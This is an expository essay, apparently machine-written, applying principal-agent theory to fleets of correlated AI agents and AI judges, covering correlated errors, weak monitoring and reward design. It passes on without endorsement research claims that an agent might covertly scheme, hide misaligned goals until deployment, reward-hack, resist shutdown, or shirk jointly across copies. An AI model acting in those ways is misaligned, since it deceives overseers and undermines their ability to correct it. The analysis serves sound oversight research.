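# Incentive design when one principal oversees many correlated AI agents

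## The contracting problem and the kinds of correlation between agents

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, for work that she cannot fully observe. Shareholders rely on managers in this way, as clients do on lawyers. In contract theory, the branch of economics that deals with such relationships, economists study what the principal should reward, and how strongly, when the results she sees depend partly on the agent and partly on luck.

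The same question arises for a firm that runs AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such a firm may run thousands of agents at once, and many of them may be copies that use the same trained model and differ only in their prompt, their task or the randomness with which the model picks its words. Human employees are never that similar, and many of the ways a principal manages a large workforce, such as comparing workers or checking a few to learn about the rest, rely on workers being partly independent. Whether these methods still work for AI agents depends on what the agents share.

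### Hidden action

*Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes a model that it traces to the economist James Mirrlees. An agent chooses a level of effort e, which burdens the agent and benefits the principal. The principal sees only an outcome x, which depends on effort and chance. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. Holmström warns against reading "effort" literally. It can stand for care in checking a calculation or honesty in a report.

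A contract must meet two conditions to induce a given level of effort. The incentive constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by choosing that level as by choosing any other, and the participation constraint requires that it do at least as well by taking the job as by declining it.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates the contracting problem with a gold mine, where a find is worth either $2,000 or $500. The probability of the larger find is 2/3 if the worker tries hard and 1/3 otherwise. Under a fixed wage the worker has no reason to try, so the employer pays as little as she can, which is nothing in this example, and expects a profit of $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find means that trying raises the worker's expected pay by about $33. If that is enough to make the effort worthwhile,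 the worker tries, and the employer's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

The bonus pays the worker about $67 on average for effort that costs at most $33. An employer could recover the difference by charging a fee for the job, but only if the worker has money. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) builds its basic model on this restriction, called limited liability, under which payments go only from the principal to the agent. The restriction suits AI agents, which by default have no wealth to forfeit. The other classic obstacle is risk, which leads to a formula simple enough to extend to many agents.

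### The linear contract

The agent's output is x = e + ε, where e is its effort and ε is normal noise with mean zero and variance V. The principal pays a + bx, a salary a plus a share b of output. Effort costs the agent e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before.

Pay now has mean a + be and variance b²V. An agent that dislikes risk values such a gamble at less than its mean, and the difference is the risk premium. For an agent with exponential utility, the premium under normal noise comes to exactly ½rb²V, where r measures the aversion to risk. After the cost of effort, the contract is therefore worth as much to the agent as a sure payment of

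a + be − e²/2 − ½rb²V.

The solution takes four steps.

1. The agent picks the e that makes this expression largest. Differentiating gives e = b, which is the incentive constraint in its simplest form: effort equals the share of output that the agent keeps.
2. The principal sets the salary so low that the agent only just accepts. If the agent's alternative is worth zero, then a = ½rb²V − b²/2.
3. Her expected profit is (1 − b)e − a. Putting in the values of e and a turns it into b − b²/2 − ½rb²V. The agent's risk premium has become her cost, because she has to pay the agent for bearing risk.
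4. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = 1/(1 + rV), and the surplus is 1/(2(1 + rV)).

If the principal could observe effort, she would ask for e = 1, pay a flat wage and obtain a surplus of 1/2. With rV = 1, the best share is 1/2, effort falls to 1/2 and the surplus is 1/4. With rV = 4, the share drops to 0.2 and the surplus to 0.1. Noise reduces the surplus even though it averages to zero, so the principal would pay to remove it from the measure of an agent's work. Georgiadis solves the same problem with an effort cost of ce²/2 in *Module 4* of a set of lecture notes on information economics, and finds b = 1/(1 + rcV). The parameter c, which measures how fast the cost of effort rises, will matter below.

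A linear contract is not the best contract in this one-shot model. Mirrlees showed that the principal can come as close as she likes to the ideal surplus by paying a flat wage and threatening a severe punishment for some very low output that an agent working properly would almost never produce. Nobody writes such contracts, and Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) gave a reason in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. Their agent acts repeatedly and observes its progress, so it can exploit any kink in the pay schedule. Holmström's example is a salesperson with a monthly target, who pushes sales into next month once this month's target is safe or hopeless. Under a linear contract, each additional sale always earns the same amount, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's setting the linear contract is optimal.

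### AI agents in the agent's role

Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should treat systems of many AI agents as principal-agent problems. In the systems they consider, a supervisor, either a human or a language model, splits a task among sub-agents and combines their results. Each sub-agent works from its own prompt, tools and context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at one time), so it has information that the supervisor lacks. The supervisor could in principle read everything, but this may take a human longer than doing the task, and a supervising model has a limited context window of its own. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer, and nobody can yet determine its intentions from its parameters. If the sub-agents' goals also differ from the supervisor's, the system has both the hidden information and the conflicting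 goals that make up the classic principal-agent problem.

On this view, economists would expect an imperfectly monitored agent to scheme, that is, to covertly pursue goals the principal does not share. Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a contract with an AI agent would be, and suggest deployment as the closest equivalent. A model that conceals its misaligned goals before deployment is then an example of adverse selection (hidden type, like a seller's knowledge of a used car's defects), and one that withholds information after deployment is an example of moral hazard.

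They reply to the objection that language models are not rational maximisers by arguing that developers train these models to optimise an objective, so the assumption fits them better than it fits people. But training a model towards an objective does not guarantee that the model pursues it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the designer's reward specification to an incomplete contract, one that cannot cover every contingency, and conclude that even if AI agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they optimise. In some of the experiments they cite, language models choose much as a textbook agent would, while others cast doubt on whether the models have stable preferences at all.

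Three things could take the place of pay. The first is money or a budget. If it goes to the company that supplies the agents, the theory applies as it stands. Alternatively, the agent may control it directly, for instance as an allowance of computing time. The second is the training reward, the score that a training procedure gives to a model's behaviour and uses to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The third is continued deployment, since the principal can keep a model in service, narrow its permissions or replace it.

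In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) doubts that much of this will work, partly because rewards and penalties rely on self-interest. AI agents may not have any, although there is limited but growing evidence that some do. Neither a profit share nor a fine would motivate a system with no use for money. Designing an agent to want money would create the conflict of interest that incentive pay is meant to fix, and an agent that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down. Much of the harm also comes from incompetence rather than a lack of motivation, as when a customer-service agent misstates company policy in answer to an unfamiliar question. Agents' speed and scale make them hard to monitor, and AI monitors carry the same risks as the agents they watch. Dismissing an agent can be costly if a business depends on it.

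The point about money is persuasive for payments to the AI system itself, but less so for the training reward, because the incentive constraint requires only that an agent's behaviour respond to the score, not that the agent want anything. Kolt's point about competence can be expressed in the formula that Georgiadis derives. An agent that cannot do better, whatever the reward, has a very large c, and as c grows, the best b goes to zero. This supports Kolt's view that incentives are wasted on such an agent, and the principal should spend on a better model or a narrower task instead.

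Risk aversion applies less well to AI agents, because a model in training does not dislike risk in the ordinary sense. Noise in the reward still does harm by making it harder for the training procedure to distinguish better behaviour from worse, but 1/(1 + rV) is then a guide to the direction of the effect and hardly to its size. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, whereas designers could in theory give AI agents rewards that rule out shirking. For an AI agent, the effort cost term is therefore better understood as the tendency towards other behaviour that training has made likely, such as giving a plausible answer instead of a checked one.

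### Many agents and a common shock

Now let N agents work for the same principal, with outputs

x_i = e_i + θ + ε_i.

The new term θ is a common shock, a random influence that hits every agent's result at once, such as an unusually hard batch of tasks. ε_i is agent i's own luck, independent of θ and of everyone else's luck. Write σ² for the total variance of the noise θ + ε_i, which is the V of the single-agent model. With efforts held fixed, the correlation between any two agents' results is

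ρ = Var(θ)/σ²,

the share of the noise that is common. It runs from 0, when the agents have nothing but their own luck, to 1, when they succeed and fail together.

Suppose the principal averages the N results, hoping that luck will cancel. The private part does cancel, and its variance falls to (1 − ρ)σ²/N. The common part sits in every result and passes into the average whole. The variance of the average is therefore

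σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N),

which falls as N grows but never below ρσ². To see how little the extra agents may add, ask how many independent agents would give an equally precise average. With n independent agents the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number,

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
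|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, reduces a thousand agents to about ten.

The effective number applies to averages, but correlation helps a principal who wants to compare agents. When she subtracts one agent's result from another's, θ cancels, and the remaining noise has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ². At ρ = 0.9, that is a tenth of the variance for independent agents. Any two agents are therefore an excellent benchmark for each other, provided that their efforts can differ, even though the average of a hundred is little more informative than one agent's result.

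### Four things that agents can share

That proviso is one reason a single number ρ is not enough to describe how agents are correlated. They can be correlated in at least four ways, which have different consequences for the principal.

The θ in the model represents shocks shared across agents' results. Holmström's informativeness principle holds that an additional signal is worth including in a contract if and only if it gives further information about what the agent did. A colleague's result does so when both agents faced the same shock, because it shows how hard the conditions were. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) gives the example of a manager whose pay depends partly on the share prices of other firms in the industry, so that the manager is not credited or blamed for an industry-wide boom or slump. In the linear contract, a principal who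 could see θ and subtract it would face noise of only (1 − ρ)V. With rV = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this would raise the best share from 0.5 to 0.91 and the surplus from 0.25 to 0.45.

Agents may also share knowledge, and with it errors, so that their beliefs are correlated. Each agent's judgement is then the truth plus a mistake common to all the agents and a mistake of its own. As before, averaging over more agents removes the individual mistakes but not the common one, so the average judgement of a panel that learned from the same data converges on the truth plus the common mistake. Hadfield and Koh give a market example. If AI agents shop for consumers and sometimes choose badly, prices still reflect what people want as long as each consumer is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and average to zero. A bias towards one marketplace shared by all the agents breaks that condition.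 In classical theory, shared knowledge can also help the principal, because she can check one agent's report against another's. If two agents saw the same event and one reports it truthfully, the other risks exposure by lying.

Both of these classical uses of correlation assume that the other agents behave as they should while one considers doing otherwise. Economists call this a unilateral deviation, and it is all that the usual incentive constraint guards against. The assumption fails when agents share their choices. Copies run on one policy, the rule by which a model turns what it sees into what it does, so training that changes the policy changes every copy's behaviour together, which is a joint deviation. All the e_i then become a single e. The difference between two results is ε_i − ε_j, which doesn't depend on effort, so comparisons look the same whether the whole fleet works or shirks.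 The average contains e only in the sum e + θ, so low effort across the fleet looks just like a hard batch of tasks. Real copies seldom behave identically, because their prompts differ and chance affects their outputs, and comparisons keep some of their value to that extent. A high measured correlation is hard to interpret because it may reflect a common shock, which helps the principal compare agents, or a common policy, which can make the comparison uninformative.

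The last kind of correlation is between the agents and whoever evaluates them. In the single-agent model, measurement error is noise unrelated to what the agent does, but an evaluator that is itself an AI model may fail on the same tasks as the agent. Suppose an agent and the model judging it each fail on 10% of tasks. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1% of tasks. If the correlation between them is 0.5, both fail on 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, so the judge is unreliable on more than half of the tasks the agent fails. Raising b doesn't help in those cases, because the measure that b multiplies is wrong, and neither does adding a second judge that fails on the same tasks.

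## How correlated AI agents and AI judges are in measurements

Researchers measure ρ by asking several models the same questions, marking each answer right or wrong, and correlating the errors. Most of these measurements date from 2025 and 2026. They show that different models share many errors and that copies of one model share most of their errors. Researchers disagree about why models share errors.

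### Panels of different models

Language models now grade much of the work of other language models, and some developers use a panel of judges from different companies, hoping their mistakes will cancel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct.

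The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges that made each kind of mistake as often as the real ones, but independently of one another. Their majority vote would have been correct about 94% of the time, 22 points above the real panel. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the real judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

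Two further datasets of 1,000 items each gave correlations of 0.354 and 0.328 and shortfalls of 14.0 and 7.6 points. The best single judge beat the panel on both. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Using judges from different companies did not help much either, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

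At ρ = 0.391, the effective number is about 2.2 for 9 agents, 2.5 for 100 and 2.6 for 10,000. The ceiling, 1/ρ, is 2.56, so nine judges supply 85% of the information that any number of such judges could. This ceiling applies when many agents answer the same question. Ten thousand agents can still complete ten thousand different tasks, but a principal who doubts one of the answers gains very little by asking the rest of the fleet the same question. She would do better to find agents with less correlated errors. At ρ = 0.2, nine judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the ceiling rises to 5.

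Kohli puts the effective number for people at 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 on the three datasets, roughly twice the figures for the models. Kohli estimated these by drawing ten labels per item from the pool of human labels, as if the annotators were interchangeable, and they imply correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16. However, the comparison favors people because the correct answer is defined as the one most annotators gave, which means only the judges can be wrong as a group.

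*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered far more models. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, those of 71 models to another 14,042, and ratings by 20 models of how well résumés matched job descriptions. When both models in a pair got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger set of models and 60% in the smaller set. If models chose among the wrong answers at random, the rates would be 13% and 33%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so comparing pairs of models with each other is more informative than comparing them with random choice. Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they had neither in common.

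### Copies of one model

A fleet often consists of copies, whose errors are even more correlated. Three papers allow a direct comparison. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared repeated answers from one strong model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on choosing between a true and a false answer to a question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million rough numerical estimates from 15 open models.

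| Measurement | ρ, copies of one model | Ceiling | ρ, different models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | 0.68 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

The rows are not comparable because the tasks differ, but in each row the value for copies is well above the value for the mixed group. Begin and colleagues also had copies of one model bet against each other in a simulated prediction market. With 5 to 40 agents, the effective number of agents stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, and the market was no more accurate than a single agent.

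Fortuna and Bertalanič show where the correlation between copies comes from. They measure errors in orders of magnitude and split the error of a model's k-th answer to question j into three parts:

error = μ + c_j + u_jk.

Here μ is the model's average bias, c_j is the further error that the model makes on question j every time, and u_jk varies from one answer to the next. If A is the variance of c_j across questions and B the average variance of u_jk, the correlation between two copies is ρ = A/(A + B). The mean squared error of an average over N copies is

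μ² + A + B/N.

Adding copies reduces only the last term. For the median model, A made up 91% of the variance, so thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Pooling their estimates reduced the typical error by 1.7%, but would have reduced it by 74% to 79% if the answers to a question had no shared error. On any given question, the individual errors u were practically uncorrelated. The copies behaved like independent draws from one distribution of answers, but that distribution was centred away from the correct answer. Letting the agents debate narrowed the spread of their answers by 93% but did not change the shared error.

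These were small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested stronger models on the cooperative card game Hanabi. Each model read a transcript of the opening rounds and inferred which of two hint conventions each player used. For players the transcript gave some evidence about, the error rate fell from 32% for GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest of the five models, to 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest. The chance that three copies of a model all misread the same player fell only from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

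Beaumaster and Schrater define the effective number differently, as the number of independent readers who would all fail together as often as the copies do. By this measure, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini are equivalent to 1.64 readers and three copies of Opus 5.5 to 1.11. The stronger model no longer made most of the occasional mistakes, but it still had mistakes that it made every time. More reasoning didn't remove these consistent mistakes. At maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer, and its three copies were equivalent to 1.10 readers.

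People showed a milder form of the same pattern. Three forecasters from a large tournament were all wrong 2.7 times as often as independent forecasters of equal accuracy would be. For copies of the five models in the Hanabi test, the ratio ranged from 3.5 to 18.6, but it rises as errors become rarer, so the comparison is rough.

Copies can also share their input. In an experiment in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), copies of one small model read a memo about an invented company and estimated its revenue. The memo was off by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 50, and each reading added its own error, so a single report was off by about 88. If 32 such reports were independent, their average would be off by about 88/√32, or 16. But they all share the memo's error, which averaging does not reduce. As a result, 95% intervals calculated by assuming independence contained the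 true value only 26% of the time. When each of 16 reports was based on a different memo, the intervals contained it 93% of the time. A principal can therefore get more information by adding identical copies, provided that their evidence differs and that the model's own reading errors are small or unshared.

### Hard questions or shared flaws

Some of this correlation would arise even between agents with nothing in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two agents err independently on each question, with an error rate of 5% on the easy half of the questions and 55% on the hard half. Each is wrong on 30% of the questions overall. Both are wrong on (0.05² + 0.55²)/2, or about 15%, of the questions, compared with 9% if all questions were equally hard. The correlation between their errors is 0.30.

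*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) concludes that question difficulty accounts for most of the correlation between models. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median agreement between two models, adjusted for what their error rates would produce by chance, was 0.498. Zinner then fitted an item-response model, a tool from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. After this adjustment, the median correlation between the remaining errors was −0.018. The two figures are on different scales, so the drop between them does not measure how much difficulty explains. The result also rests on only about 4% of the possible pairs, those with enough questions in common. In a fresh test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence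 of 0.068 remained between models from different developers.

Kohli reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Kohli's simulation of independent judges already allowed for difficulty by sorting the items into three groups according to how much the human annotators disagreed and giving each judge a separate error rate in each group. This explained 6.8% of the shortfall, and using ten groups raised this to 13.5%. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which removes every link between the judges except difficulty. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

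Kohli and Zinner disagree largely about what counts as difficulty. Kohli measures how hard an item is for people. If people find an item easy and every model gets it wrong, the shared failure counts as correlation between the models, as does any variation in difficulty within a group of items. This makes the part due to difficulty look small. Zinner infers difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models had learned the same falsehood, the questions about it would appear hard. Fitting a difficulty to each question also makes the leftover errors on that question roughly balance out across the models, which pushes their average correlation towards zero whatever caused the correlation. The two results are compatible. Kohli's method can show that the judges fail together in ways that human disagreement does not predict, and Zinner's can show that a single scale of difficulty describes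 most of the pattern, but neither can show why a question is hard for every model.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used data from Kim and colleagues to show that measured correlation depends on both the baseline and the models sampled. When they added question difficulty to the baseline, much of the excess correlation among 72 models vanished, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models also looked unrelated, and they looked correlated only as other companies' models were added to the sample. Forty random forests (a standard type of prediction program) trained on the same census data behaved the same way. Jo and colleagues also prove that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden question properties would make the models look independent. Analysts therefore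 have to decide in advance which similarities to treat as expected, and Jo and colleagues recommend reporting results under several baselines.

Other evidence depends less on that choice, and it suggests that models share flaws that question difficulty does not explain. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could shorten two models' responses to the same prompt when it processed them together. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers. They compared each pair with how often the other 36 models agreed on wrong answers to the same questions, so tempting wrong answers alone cannot explain the result. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22.

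In the Hanabi test, three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong at once 18.6 times as often as independent readers would be. Item difficulty, estimated with an item-response model, accounted for a factor of 11.2. The remaining factor of 1.66 was specific to Opus 5.5, and the two weakest models had no such remainder. The difficulty estimates again came from the five models themselves, four of which were versions of Claude, so the factor of 1.66 may be an underestimate.

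Begin and colleagues compared open models on the same questions before and after preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer that people prefer or a reward model rates highly. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. They conclude that preference training causes the correlation. However, in Fortuna and Bertalanič's formula, ρ = A/(A + B), the correlation also rises when B falls, that is, when each copy becomes more consistent. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, also raised the correlation, from 0.54 to 0.85, with little change in accuracy. Preference training may therefore have made the copies repeat errors that the model already tended to make, without giving it new ones.

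A few shared errors come from faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and that the answer key was wrong on some questions where nearly all the models gave the same "wrong" answer. In 22 of Kohli's 51 unanimous failures, no label had the support of half the annotators. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their own answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as suspect. Removing those questions changed the shared error by only about 5%, so faulty keys cannot be the main explanation there.

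The cause of the correlation does not matter to a principal who averages answers, because the average is equally wrong either way. It matters when she compares agents, because task difficulty is a common shock that cancels in the comparison. It also matters when she considers paying for a second model, which will help with a flaw specific to the first but not with questions that every available model gets wrong.

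### When every agent fails

With two agents, the error rates and the correlation together determine how often both fail. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this to two models that check the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

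The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is what correlation adds. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets, mostly by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

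The formula explains why so little changed. Two models that each accept 25% of false claims both accept 13.0% of them at ρ = 0.36 and 11.1% at ρ = 0.26. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 20% lowers this to 9.8%. Lower accuracy can therefore outweigh the benefit of a more diverse checker.

With three or more agents, the pairwise correlation no longer determines how often all of them fail. Suppose three agents attempt the same 100 tasks, each agent fails on 20, and each pair fails together on 8. Every pairwise correlation is then 0.25, and the effective number is 2. Both of the following fleets fit these figures.

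| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| No agent fails | 64 tasks | 56 tasks |
| Exactly one fails | 12 | 36 |
| Exactly two fail | 24 | 0 |
| All three fail | 0 | 8 |

In fleet A at least one agent is always right, so a principal who looks into every disagreement will find every error. In fleet B she will miss the 8 errors that all the agents share. If she takes a majority vote instead, fleet B makes 8 errors and fleet A makes 24, which is more than a single agent makes. She cannot tell which fleet she has from any statistic computed from pairs of agents.

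Chen proves that for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail on the same question. The mathematics is classical, as Chen notes. If all the agents fail on a share β of the questions, no method that selects one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β, whether it selects by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model.

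Chen also shows how β can remain high however many agents there are. Suppose 5% of tasks defeat every agent, and on the rest each agent fails independently 10% of the time. The correlation between two agents is then 0.31. Three agents all fail on 5.1% of tasks, and a thousand agents all fail on 5.0%. In a standard statistical model with the same error rate and pairwise correlation, but where the dependence comes from a smoothly varying common factor, the share of tasks that all agents fail would approach zero as agents are added.

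Chen found that AI models all fail together well more often than such statistical models predict. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 AI models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2%, though this is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. A simpler version was accurate for pairs but underestimated joint failure by more as the pool grew. Joint failure also depended on the question format. On 79 graduate-level science questions, the AI models never all failed when they could choose from a list of answers, but they all failed on 10 of the same questions when they had to write the answer themselves. Agents at work seldom have a list to choose from, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often a whole fleet fails.

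All of these measurements required an answer key, which a principal usually lacks for the work she delegates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores cannot replace an answer key. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better and the judges had rated it accurately. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they do not share, so the principal needs some check from outside the panel to detect the shared ones.

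## How one training signal sets the incentives of every copy

Copies of one model make the same mistakes together because they run on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning adjusts these weights based on the scores that a reward function gives to the model's attempts at many tasks. The reward function sets incentives for the copies roughly as pay does for a workforce, except that a single function shapes every copy at once.

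### Training as a contract

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, model this comparison as a Stackelberg game that has an exact solution. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other then makes its best response. Here, the reward provider moves first and the language model second.

| Contracting | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
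| Principal | The provider of the reward function |
| Agent | The language model |
| Action | A policy, meaning a probability for each possible response to a prompt |
| Outcome | The response that the model produces |
| Payment | The reward for that response, between 0 and a maximum B |
| Cost of effort | A penalty for moving away from the base model |

The last row needs some explanation. Training usually starts from a base model that already writes fluently, and developers penalise the new policy for straying from it. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours responses that the old one rarely gave. The model then maximises

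expected reward − λ × divergence from the base model,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best response to any reward function has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/λ).

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a base model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and λ is 1. If the provider uses these values as the rewards, they are too weak to overcome the model's left-leaning tendency, so the neutral response rises only to 23% and the user gets 1.23 on average. If the provider exaggerates the rewards to 3 for the neutral response and 0 for the left-leaning one, the neutral response rises to 69% and the user gets 1.69.

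Wang and colleagues prove that the user should exaggerate as far as the reward limit allows, giving the maximum reward B to every response whose value to her is above a threshold and nothing to those below it. The threshold equals the average value that the trained policy delivers, which is 1.69 in the example with B = 3. Raising the reward for one response slightly makes that response more likely and all the others less likely, which helps the user exactly when that response is worth more than the current average.

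Wang and colleagues' model lacks two features of an employment contract. The AI model cannot decline the job, so there is no participation constraint, and the provider gives up nothing by raising the reward. In Helou (2026), *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, by contrast, every payment that raises the agent's return lowers the principal's by the same amount. Wang and colleagues' model bounds the reward because of the danger of reward hacking, in which an AI model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is measured. The limit B restricts how far the policy can move from the base model, and so how far it can move towards exploiting such flaws.

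The limit does not remove the danger. Suppose the base model gives the ordinary response 89% of the time, the good one 10% and a worthless one 1%, and the reward function scores the worthless response as highly as the good one. Honest rewards of 1, 2 and 2 raise the worthless response to 2.3%, and the exaggerated rewards of 0, 3 and 3 raise it to 6.5%. If 10,000 copies answer one prompt each, the exaggerated rewards produce about 650 worthless answers, compared with 100 from the base model. As in any contract, stronger incentives are useful only if the measure is sound, but here one mistake in the measure affects every agent.

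Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of their rule on two open models with 8 billion parameters. They steered each model's choice of words as it answered, without retraining it. In one setting, the average score was 2.76 without steering, 3.23 with a standard method and 3.33 with the new rewards. GPT-4 rated the new responses at least as good as the standard ones in about 67% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiments support the rule for setting rewards, but they involve one model answering one user at a time.

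### One copy deviates, or all of them do

With many copies, a copy's reward may depend on what the others do, and then it matters which deviations the principal guards against. The usual incentive constraint requires

u(comply, others comply) ≥ u(deviate, others comply).

If all the copies share one policy, the relevant condition may instead be

u(all comply) ≥ u(all deviate).

Suppose ten copies work for one principal. Careful work raises a copy's result from 0 to 1 and uses computing time worth 0.4, which the principal deducts from its reward. Before this deduction, she could set each copy's reward to its own result, its result minus the average of the other nine, or a tenth of the total for all ten.

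| Reward before the deduction | All work | One shirks: its payoff | All shirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result minus the others' average | −0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| A tenth of the total | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

Rewarding each copy for its own result passes both tests, because a copy loses by shirking whether it shirks alone or with the whole fleet. Rewarding each copy relative to the others passes only the usual test. A copy that shirks alone loses 0.6, but each copy gains 0.4 if the whole fleet shirks together. Rewarding copies for their shared total fails the usual test, because a copy that shirks alone gains 0.3, and human teams rewarded this way would be prone to free-riding. It passes the second test, because each copy loses 0.6 if the whole fleet shirks together.

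The way a training procedure assigns credit determines which comparison governs training. Let x be the probability that one copy works and y the probability that each of the others does. The first copy's expected payoff is 0.6x − y under the relative reward and 0.9y − 0.3x under the shared total. Many procedures credit each attempt with its own reward and treat the other copies' behaviour in that round as fixed. Training then responds only to the effect of x, so it encourages work under the relative reward (+0.6) and shirking under the shared total (−0.3). Because the copies have the same weights, each update changes y along with x, but the next update again ignores how the change in y affected every copy's payoff. Under the shared total, the fleet can therefore end up shirking, even though this lowers every copy's payoff from 0.6 to 0.

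A developer might instead select between whole versions of a model, running each as a complete fleet and keeping the one with the highest total payoff. Within each fleet x equals y, so selection follows the combined effect of x and y. It favours a version that shirks under the relative reward, where the combined effect is −0.4, and one that works under the shared total, where it is +0.6. Training has the same tendency if it credits every copy's actions with the entire fleet's payoff. The theory of large populations makes a similar distinction between mean-field games and mean-field control.

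Real development often combines both. A developer may train a model on individual attempts, choose among several trained versions by their overall results, and later replace the model if the fleet performs poorly. A reward scheme should then pass both tests. Rewarding each copy for its own result passes both in this example, but it leaves in the reward the common shock that comparing agents is meant to remove.

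### Rewards relative to a group

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, builds such a comparison into training. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

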